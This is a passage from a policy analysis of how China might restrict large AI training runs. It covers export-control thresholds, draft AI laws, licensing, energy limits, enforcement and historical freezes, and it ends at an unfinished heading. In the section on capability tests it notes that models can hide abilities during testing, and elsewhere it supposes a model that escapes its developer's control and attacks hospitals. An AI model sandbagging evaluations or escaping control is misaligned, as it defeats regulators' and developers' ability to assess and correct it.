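The closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) had begun by June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that MOFCOM led them and that the NDRC was involved. Besides model thresholds, officials considered restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak proprietary AI technology, according to RANE. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that MOFCOM was also consulting chipmakers, and that one aim was to stop Western buyers from acquiring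 China's star start-ups.

Officials were considering a tiered scheme for models. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes simple licensing for less advanced models and more extensive controls and monitoring for the most advanced. Under the strictest options Gradient Flow describes, the most capable future models would have stayed in China. Officials had not yet decided anything, and the only written proposal known to outsiders was an unofficial one from a roundtable of legal scholars.

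Restricting the best models to the domestic market would have made the largest training runs less profitable. The October draft lets companies sell to foreign customers through APIs, and whether it bans a large model outright depends on the model's training data, not its capability.

Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautioned against reading too much into Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source. Xi asked in the same speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals. Near-automatic licences for open releases look like an attempt to achieve both. Companies also seem to have influenced the details. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the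 published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

The 10^26 figure may have been borrowed from American rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework proposed export controls on closed models trained with at least that many operations. A Chinese state think tank translated the framework that May, days after Washington announced plans to withdraw it. The translation, 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), expresses the hope that it will be useful to Chinese government departments, and a MOFCOM website hosts a copy. This evidence is only circumstantial, since California and the earlier American executive order use the same number.

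### Does the threshold affect training?

On the most natural reading, the draft does not restrict training. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology, so its requirements apply only when technology crosses the border or is transferred to a foreign party. Yuyuan Tantian writes that the aim is to manage the act of exporting, not the technology itself. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in Inner Mongolia, use it throughout China and sell API access abroad without needing a licence under the draft.

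The choice of technologies also suggests that Beijing values large runs. MOFCOM says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so the list partly reflects what China thinks it does well. When the ministries added battery manufacturing in 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) took the change as a sign that China was confident it led the world in the field. Listing the engineering behind 10,000-card clusters is more like protecting an asset than preparing to ban its use.

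The treatment of open-weight models is even harder to reconcile with a plan to limit training. If officials thought a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was too dangerous to create, they would probably not offer a near-automatic licence to publish it worldwide. MOFCOM mentions keeping AI under human control, but mainly in connection with narrower tools, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

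The draft could also make a ban slightly easier to write. It would give Chinese regulators an official definition of a very large training run, which they could copy into a licensing rule or an ethics review. This would save them only a little debate, because the number was already available from abroad and choosing one is among the easier parts of writing a ban.

Because licences would depend on training compute, officials could also reasonably ask applicants how they calculated it, and over time they might learn a good deal about the largest runs. But their information would have a large gap, because companies that sell only in China, or that keep their weights private and serve foreigners only through an API, would have no export to report. MOFCOM would learn most about the developers that publish their models, which already tend to disclose more.

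Some companies might train smaller models to avoid needing a licence, but the top-ten test makes this a poor strategy. A developer that stayed at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would still need a licence if its model were one of the world's best, so it would have to make a worse product to escape the controls. Most developers also have easier ways to reach foreign users, through an API or an open release. The incentive to train a smaller model is strongest for companies that sell private copies of good but not outstanding models to foreign banks or governments, and few such companies are likely to be planning runs near 10^26 FLOP.

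The draft gives Beijing more influence over companies' plans than these details suggest, because Beijing could later stop granting licences automatically. In a Straits Times opinion piece, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so. If MOFCOM began to refuse licences for models above 10^26 FLOP, the rule would still limit release rather than training, but developers who depend on open releases to win foreign users would have less reason to train such models.

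The draft might directly affect a training run if part of it takes place abroad. A Chinese company that moved a partly trained model to a data centre in Malaysia to finish training could be exporting restricted technology. The draft offers automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad, and for joint research using foreign resources. It is less clear how MOFCOM would treat a cluster rented from a foreign owner. If MOFCOM refused licences for such transfers, it could stop some large runs outside China, though companies could still do them in China if they had enough chips.

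## What legal forms could an official ban take, and is one being drafted?

Beijing is preparing a comprehensive AI law, which would be the natural place for a cap on training, but nothing it has published about the law mentions a cap. The government has not released a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Chinese legal scholars have written several drafts of their own, which contain some of the tools a ban would need, including a licence that covers research and a special category for very large models.

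### Where the national AI law stands

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). By 2025 official plans no longer named an "AI law" and referred instead to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Zhang, a scholar quoted by Geopolitechs, denied that the project had become less important and thought Beijing wanted to coordinate one main law with others on data, algorithms and applications. In April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, said the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the risk-based approach of the EU, whose AI law includes a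 compute threshold.

The government's tone changed on 11 May 2026, when the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The NPC Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It told the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, with a review to be scheduled as circumstances allowed. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans and explains that the legislature has listed AI legislation as a preparatory item, which means no date has been set for a first reading.

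The latest official statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. As Caixin reported, Wang said China would speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation. It would also improve laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI.

The Chinese wording for the law on computing power is about safeguarding computing power as a shared resource, which does not suggest a limit on training. The Cybersecurity Law's article on AI treats computing power the same way. A limit could more plausibly appear in the life-cycle standards, because a model's life cycle includes its training, but Wang did not say what those standards would contain.

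No AI bill appears to have reached a first reading. On 6 November the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, among others, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature can act quickly. The corruption law had its first reading at a session that opened on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and passed about ten weeks later. An AI law would be more contentious, but parliamentary procedure would not delay it for long if the leadership wanted one urgently.

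Scholars close to the process mostly want the law to help the industry. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) told Legal Daily that China should write rules for separate fields first and a unified law once conditions allow. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include making data and computing power easier to obtain, clarifying liability, and giving algorithm filing and security assessment a higher legal rank. The last change could matter for a ban because the legislature could require filing at an earlier stage when it writes the duty into law, though Zhi doesn't propose this.

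Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) opens with a report that OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models in August because of rising risks. The lawyers interviewed then discuss the legality of training data, labels on AI-generated content and who should pay for harm, but none of them proposes that China also limit scaling.

### What the academic drafts would permit

The most relevant text is a model law that CASS researchers published in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) would have a national AI authority keep a "negative list" of risky products and services. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a permit, while products off the list would require only filing. Because the permit covers development as well as release, the authority could effectively ban large training runs by adding models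 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the list and refusing every application. The legislature would not have to vote again.

A separate group of scholars circulated a draft law in 2024 that mentions size directly. It creates a category of "critical AI", which includes foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, though it gives no figure for that level. These models would be supervised more closely, but developers would not need a licence to train them. The draft is also fairly generous to developers and would let them train on copyrighted material in most cases, according to CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 10 has the state guide the allocation of national computing resources. This could in principle support rationing, but the article is about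 building more infrastructure.

The newest draft, from Zhejiang University in September 2026, takes a different view of risk. The drafters spent about half a year on it, visited more than 20 companies, spoke to ministries, and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's digital law institute, told 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it, and not from how powerful the machine is. The draft grades each of these separately:

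- four levels of ability to act, from assisting a person to acting autonomously;
- four levels of "cognitive maturity", which covers accuracy, robustness and human control, among other things;
- three levels of impact for the task.

A hospital could use a modest system to sort routine scans, for example, but should not leave difficult diagnoses to it. Sun's account of the scheme does not mention training compute. An enormous model with reliable judgement would be acceptable for a harmless task, but a small, erratic one would not be acceptable for controlling a power station. However, the draft bars anyone from developing, deploying or using prohibited applications, whatever the impact of the task. It would therefore forbid some development, but it defines what is forbidden by use.

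These drafts show that Chinese lawyers take seriously the ideas of a licence for development, a category based on scale and a prohibition on development, but they are weak evidence of what Beijing intends. When a Chinese journal brought scholars together to discuss the law in 2024, its editors wrote that the aims, structure and detailed rules were still in dispute (杨, 张, 周 and colleagues, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*). The most recent draft, according to Caixin, responds to companies' complaints that they must complete too many procedures in advance, and a licence to train would add another.

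### Five forms a ban could take

The speeds below are rough estimates that assume China's leaders have already decided to act.

| Form | Who could issue it | Speed | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | NPC Standing Committee or State Council | Weeks to a year | Planned and cumulative FLOP |
| Prohibition | NPC Standing Committee, State Council or, with a weaker basis, a ministry | Two months to a year | FLOP, perhaps with a capability test |
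| Mandatory standard | State Council or the national standards authorities | One to two years | FLOP by a fixed method, or test results |
| Data-centre and energy limits | NDRC, the energy regulator and local governments | Weeks for new sites, longer for existing ones | Chips, megawatts or time on a cluster |
| Emergency suspension | State Council, or another authority with emergency powers | Hours to days | Named projects or clusters |

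### A licence to train

China's Administrative Licensing Law allows a national law to create a licence, or a State Council regulation if no law covers the matter. The State Council can also create one by issuing a decision when it considers this necessary, but it must later replace the decision with a law or regulation unless the licence is temporary. Ministries cannot create licences, so the CAC could run a licensing scheme only after a higher body had created it.

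A licence would let officials approve nearly everything at first and tighten later. They could also attach conditions, such as extra security or a test halfway through the run. The law normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of 10. Time spent on testing and expert review does not count, so an agency could stall by repeatedly asking for more tests.

Licensing is difficult because the regulator has to judge a planned training run, and plans can change. Suppose the Hangzhou company from earlier sections intends to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, so the company needs no licence if the threshold is 10^26. The model turns out well, and the company uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The regulator will find out too late unless the rule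 counts cumulative compute and makes the company apply before it exceeds the threshold.

### A prohibition in a law or ministry rule

A flat prohibition would spare officials from assessing applications and send the clearest signal to companies and foreign governments. If the NPC Standing Committee passed it as a law, it could carry heavy penalties, including criminal penalties, which no lower body can create.

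A ministry rule would be much weaker. Under a 2021 State Council notice, a ministry that creates a new fine without a law or regulation behind it can usually set it at no more than RMB 100,000 (about $15,000) unless the State Council approves more. A large training run costs far more than that, so the ministry would have to rely on other threats, such as refusing to accept the filing for the company's next chatbot. The rule could still arrive fairly quickly, since the Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in 2023 about four months after the public draft.

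Drafters would also have to decide how to treat runs already under way. If a company had used 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a run when a 10^26 limit took effect, it might have to stop with an unfinished model. Exempting existing runs would be fairer, but if Beijing published the draft for comment first, developers would rush to start runs before the limit took effect.

### A mandatory standard

Most of China's AI standards are formally voluntary, but one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory. It took effect in September 2025 alongside a CAC rule. Under the Standardization Law, companies may not produce, sell or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Ministries propose mandatory standards, and the national standards authorities organise the work. Drafting, consultation and approval commonly take a year or more.

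Beijing has often tested rules on a small scale before making them national. In autonomous driving and financial AI, for example, local pilots led to national standards (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025, *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*). A compute limit could follow the same path, perhaps beginning with a recommended method for counting FLOP.

A standard alone probably would not work well as a ban, because it is unclear whether a model that never leaves the laboratory is legally a "product".

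A company that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that it had produced nothing for sale and provided no service. A standard would be more useful to support a licence or a prohibition, by defining what counts towards the total and which records a developer must keep.

### Limits on data centres and electricity

The NDRC and its local counterparts could restrict the facilities that large runs need. New projects that use more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year generally have to pass an energy review. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use roughly 114 million kilowatt-hours, assuming it takes about 82 million chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved per chip, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

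However, an electricity limit controls how fast a company can train, not how much. Finishing that run in three months would take about 52 megawatts, but finishing it in a year would take only 13. A ceiling low enough to prevent the year-long run would also stop many data centres that only answer users' questions. Officials could avoid this problem by limiting how many chips each customer may use for training, and for how long, but they would then need to know what each customer was doing.

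Refusing permits for new sites would also fail to stop large runs at existing facilities. China's first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips is already operating, according to Yuyuan Tantian. If its chips were as fast as DeepSeek's, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

Current policy also strongly favors expanding AI computing. The NDRC says that China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 was 2.8 times that of a year earlier, and it cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in new investment in the computing network by 2030. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that the same officials warned against everyone rushing in at once and asked for orderly construction. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) describes the aim as less waste and greater efficiency. Central coordination would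 give Beijing a way to restrict training later, though that isn't its purpose.

Unless a published rule stated a size limit for training runs, a ban imposed this way would be unofficial.

### An emergency suspension

After a serious accident, Beijing would probably act without waiting for an AI law. The Emergency Response Law allows governments to restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and to suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. Lawmakers amended it on 6 November 2026, but they amended it in a package of 15 laws, so the change is only weak evidence that they had AI in mind.

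The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. It would fairly clearly apply to a model that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking hospitals, but it might not apply to a worrying result in a laboratory test. In that case, officials who wanted to act on the result would need to interpret the law broadly or use national security powers.

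An order of this kind would most likely name companies or clusters, because nobody would have time to calculate FLOP. It could halt training within hours, but developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, and can resume from the latest one when the order ends. Officials would have to seal or delete the checkpoints to make the halt permanent. They would also have to decide whether to turn the suspension into a lasting rule.

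For now, the NDRC is publicly calling for cooperation in response to AI accidents. Wang said on 3 November that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026, and called for shared standards, warnings about vulnerabilities and a coordinated response, according to 财闻's *人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). The remarks did not include a call to stop training.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

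A big advantage of regulating by compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas inspectors can test abilities only once a model exists. A high compute threshold would also not affect most universities and start-ups, which cannot afford runs of that size.

Later training makes total compute harder to define. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose the model writes eight equally long answers to every problem and the developer trains it only on the best. For each token used in training, writing takes about 16 operations per parameter and training takes about 6. A rule that counted only the training operations would miss nearly three-quarters of the compute. Counting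 both would require separating answers written for training from answers written for customers, which the developer may later train on as well.

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is a more serious problem. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% of a 10^26 threshold, even if the teacher used a hundred times as much. The ban would stop Chinese companies from training new teachers above the limit, but they could still train students on the outputs of older or foreign models. Regulators could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but this would be absurd for a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers, and a developer might not know how much compute a foreign teacher had used.

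A fixed threshold also gets weaker over time, because developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for four years, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.6 × 10^24, about half the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. To keep the ban at the same level of ability, regulators would have to cut the threshold by almost two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies under the ban.

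Splitting a run across sites is easier to address, at least when drafting the law. Three data centres could each contribute 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model and stay below a per-site limit of 10^26, even though the total would exceed it. A limit on the total compute used to train a model would cover this, provided the law also treated related companies as one developer. It would be harder to apply if independent companies trained separate parts and combined them later.

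Chinese companies could also train abroad. Beijing can write a law that binds companies registered in China and the subsidiaries they control, wherever their chips are, and it has considerable influence over executives whose families and main business are in China. But it cannot inspect a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, and founders who expected a ban might set up their companies abroad from the start. The proposed export rules would help stop such training only if the developer moved controlled technology out of China.

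The usual reply to these objections is to let regulators revise the threshold, as the European Commission already can under the AI Act. In China the easiest way would be for the law to create the ban and leave the threshold to the State Council or a ministry, much as the CASS model law leaves the contents of its negative list to an AI authority. Companies would then have less certainty, since a project that was legal when they bought the chips might be illegal by the time they used them.

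Officials could also use compute to decide which models to examine, and a capability test to decide which ones must stop training. A licence might allow a developer to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP, require tests of the partly trained model for skills such as cyberattacks, and permit training up to 10^26 only if the model passed. This would catch fewer harmless models, such as a very large one for weather forecasting. But models can hide abilities in tests, and a developer can draw out new ones afterwards. The tests are also immature. Sun says the Zhejiang draft still needs a way to test cognitive maturity and a definition of how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

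I think compute is

 a reasonable basis for a ban meant to last two or three years, and a poor one for a ban meant to last until 2040 unless somebody keeps revising it. Smaller models would gradually acquire the abilities that the ban was supposed to prevent, while the official figure stayed the same.

### Enforcement inside China

Enforcement would be easiest against the largest developers. Few organisations can gather tens of thousands of AI chips, and most of those that can depend on the state for permits, power or customers. Officials could require these developers to declare large runs in advance. They could also require cloud companies to report any customer that used a large cluster for weeks at a time.

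Inspectors could then compare the developer's figure with the hardware records. Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its cloud provider logged 50,000 chips in use for 100 days. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or chips that were serving users. To tell, the inspectors would need job logs and checkpoints, and engineers who could read them.

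A ban would be harder to enforce on hardware that doesn't appear in official records. Some Chinese companies have obtained American chips despite US export controls. They already have good reason to keep quiet about where those chips are, and a ban would give them another.

Local governments might also be reluctant to enforce a ban. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, published draft rules in August 2026 to promote its AI industry. 每日商报's *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026) reports that the draft treats a shortage of computing power as one of the industry's main problems and proposes sharing computing power between regions. A national ban would require Hangzhou to police companies it is trying to supply with more computing power. Beijing could send its own inspectors or make local leaders personally responsible for violations, which would probably be enough for a few dozen large clusters. Enforcement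 would be much harder if training came to need less compute and the threshold had to be lowered to a level that hundreds of companies could reach.

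## How has China halted technologies before, with and without a published rule?

Since 2011 China has paused new nuclear plants, stopped approving video games, shut down cryptocurrency mines and made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Beijing published some of these decisions, but companies learned of others from a phone call or when approvals stopped arriving. A more recent case is the closest parallel to a ban on large training runs, because it involves the chips those runs need and the companies a ban would target.

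### How window guidance works

"Window guidance" now refers to informal instructions from almost any Chinese regulator, but the term comes from central banking. The Bank of Japan used to tell commercial banks how much they could lend, and the "window" was the counter where the banks dealt with the central bank. The People's Bank of China adopted the practice and the name. Practice varies, but an instruction about chips or training would probably go roughly as follows.

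Once a ministry or Party commission decides what it wants, its officials phone a company's government-relations staff or summon its executives to a meeting. They may meet companies together or separately, and a provincial bureau may make the call on Beijing's behalf. For AI companies, the call would most likely come from the NDRC, the CAC or the industry ministry, each of which controls something the companies need.

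Officials put little in writing. They may read the instruction aloud and let people take notes, or they may send questions that make their wishes clear. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had written to companies to ask why they needed an Nvidia chip when Chinese alternatives existed. Such a letter doesn't forbid the purchase, but few recipients would fail to see that officials disapproved of it. Companies also can't challenge it in court, because the Supreme People's Court excludes "administrative guidance" from the acts that people can contest.

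The company then cancels or postpones whatever the officials object to, and gives a commercial reason or none. It has good reason to obey even though the request has no legal force, because the same officials decide on its data centres, product filings and mergers. Some companies try to avoid part of the request, for example by buying a small quantity or doing the work abroad.

Foreign reporters usually break the news after hearing it from two or three people at the companies or their suppliers. Officials rarely confirm it, and often don't quite deny it either. When the news site The Information reported in July 2026 that China would let companies buy some American chips, a Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that the country's position had been consistent and called for cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

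Officials can reverse the guidance with just another call, because there is no published rule to repeal. They can relax it for one company and not for another, or leave it in place for many years, particularly when they only have to withhold a licence. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives the example of foreign payment cards. China lost a World Trade Organization case in 2012 over keeping them out of its domestic market, but Mastercard did not get an operating licence until 2020 or process its first domestic payment until 2024. Visa was still waiting in June 2026.

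### The curbs on Nvidia chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to satisfy American export rules. Chinese customers bought hundreds of thousands of them, which earned the company $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings. Washington blocked the chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Beijing then began to object. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Over the next few weeks, officials privately discouraged companies from buying the H20, most strongly for government work.

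Nvidia sold almost no H20s after Washington's reversal. It reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, compared with the billions the product had earned before. Brookings, however, writes that Nvidia sold none after the reversal.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had also made for China, and to cancel their orders. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. This instruction went further than the earlier guidance on the H20, which had left companies some room to justify a purchase.

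The H200 was a bigger test, because it is much more powerful than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's best. President Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and it later cleared about ten companies. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, but about two weeks later news agencies reported that officials had approved a first large batch. Despite the reported approval, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May.

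Brookings suggests four reasons for the refusal:

- Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry;
- it expected Washington to change the rules again;
- it thought Chinese companies could manage with domestic chips;
- it cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

The first two explanations are the most convincing. The third fits later events less well, because the companies kept asking for the chips and Beijing partly gave in. None of the four concerns the dangers of large models.

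Beijing loosened the block in July. The Straits Times reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency. A week later, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). At the end of the month, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cited market sources who described direct pressure from Beijing on AI companies to use more local chips.

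By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the NDRC had to approve each purchase. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told buyers they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, a separate customs territory.

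At DeepSeek's speed per chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eleven months on 10,000 chips and five weeks on 100,000. A company with only 10,000 chips would therefore have found such a run impractical, even though nobody had told it not to train a large model. But these companies also had domestic chips, older Nvidia chips and rented computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

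By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If all the chips were linked together, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under six days. They would need about 840 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong cannot power them.

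The block had gaps, however. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Nvidia also sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be around 90,000 chips at about $27,000 each, a price that circulated when Washington first allowed the sales.

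On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing may have been behind the halt, but a scandal at Nvidia is another plausible cause. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier over an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links the scandal to closer scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as markedly more cautious about the Chinese market. As of early December neither the company nor either government appears to have given a reason.

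Officials restricted where the chips came from, not what companies did with them, so this was not an unofficial ban on large training runs. A company could train as large a model as it liked on Huawei chips. But for about a year, and mostly without a published rule, Beijing kept its largest technology companies from buying hardware they badly wanted. It also started asking those companies how many chips they needed and what for, which is much of what a regulator would ask before deciding whether to allow a large run.

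### New nuclear plants after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Five days later China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants until it had a nuclear safety plan. The suspension included projects that had already begun preparatory work. The State Council made the decision at a regular executive meeting and published it the same day, without passing a law or regulation.

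China then had 13 reactors operating and more than two dozen under construction, the largest building programme in the world. Construction continued while inspectors spent about nine months checking the plants. They found most of them sound but wanted some changes, such as better flood defences at Qinshan, the country's oldest plant.

The freeze lasted 19 months. On 24 October 2012 the State Council approved the safety plan and a new development plan, and builders started on another reactor within weeks. New plants had to meet the strictest international safety standards, and until at least 2015 they had to be on the coast. The coastal restriction lasted longer than the freeze. Three inland projects had already prepared their sites, but by 2025 none had begun construction.

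The government also scaled back its plans for nuclear capacity. Before the accident, officials had talked of 70 gigawatts or more by 2020. The new target was 58, and China ended 2020 with about 51.

Reactor approvals later stopped a second time, without any announcement. The government approved eight reactors in 2015 and then no new commercial ones until 2019. Delays to the first AP1000 reactors, an American design, and a surplus of electricity probably explain most of the gap, but a foreign observer in 2017 could not have been sure whether a freeze was in force. From 2022 to 2025, China approved at least ten reactors a year.

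The 2011 freeze on new reactors did fairly little damage because builders could finish the ones they had started, and a reactor takes five years or more to build. A large training run takes a few months. If Beijing suspended new runs and let existing ones finish, the exempt runs would all end within months, and Chinese developers would miss more than one generation of models during a 19-month freeze.

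### Two stops in video-game approvals

A company that wants to charge for a video game in China needs an approval number from the state. At the end of March 2018, the state stopped issuing them without announcing a freeze. The government was moving responsibility for games to the Communist Party's propaganda department, and officials were also worried about addiction and short-sightedness among children. Investors didn't grasp how serious the freeze was until mid-August, when Bloomberg reported it and Tencent, China's largest games company, announced its first fall in quarterly profit in more than a decade.

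Two weeks later, eight ministries published a plan to prevent short-sightedness that included limiting the number of new online games. This gave the freeze a partial public justification five months after it began. Approvals resumed in December 2018, about nine months after they stopped.

The second stop followed the same pattern. Regulators published a list of approved games on 22 July 2021 and did not publish another until 11 April 2022. In between, they limited under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week. They made that rule public, but not the stop in approvals. In September the South China Morning Post reported that Beijing had frozen approvals, then corrected the story to say it had slowed them. No new list appeared for another seven months, so the first version was closer to the truth.

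Tencent and its main rival, NetEase, had to wait until September 2022 for their next approvals. Regulators approved more than 9,000 games in 2017 but only about 500 in 2022. Large companies survived on income from games they had already released, and industry revenue still grew about 5% in 2018, though it fell about 10% in 2022. Small studios with one unreleased game had no income, and thousands of games businesses closed.

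Studios could keep writing games throughout both stops. The CAC could similarly stop accepting filings for new chatbots, immediately and without changing any rule. Developers could still train models, but companies that depend on Chinese consumers would soon run short of money for training.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger and earn new coins when they succeed. China was the centre of the industry because it had cheap coal power in the north and hydropower in the south-west. The central government had for years disliked mining, which it saw as a financial risk and a waste of electricity.

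On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Its statement set no deadline or penalties, but provincial governments acted quickly. Inner Mongolia, which was already closing mines to meet its energy targets, proposed harsher punishments within days. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. Most of the visible industry had gone by September, when the NDRC and ten other bodies published the formal national rule, a notice that banned new mines and ordered a phase-out of existing ones.

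The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, where they share work and rewards. It put China's share of global mining at 44% in May 2021 and at zero in July and August. The estimate rose to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt an industry that size in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought it more likely that miners had stayed in China and hidden their locations until they felt safer. A later estimate, from the mining data firm Hashrate Index, gave China about 14% in October 2025.

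Cambridge's September figure corresponds to about 30 billion billion calculations per second. A good mining machine of the time performed about 100 trillion per second and drew 3.25 kilowatts, so the hidden miners would have needed around 300,000 such machines and about a gigawatt of power. That is about 19 times the 52 megawatts that a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

A large training run would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can put ten in a warehouse and ten more in a village with a small hydropower station. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly over very fast links, so developers concentrate them in a few large buildings. Officials who had trouble finding scattered mines would find a 50-megawatt data centre much more easily. A training run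 spread across many sites would be harder to catch, and researchers are working on ways to spread runs like this.

Beijing also punished an official who had protected cryptocurrency miners, which local leaders elsewhere probably noticed. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, former Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company with money and electricity.

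### The ban on implanting edited embryos

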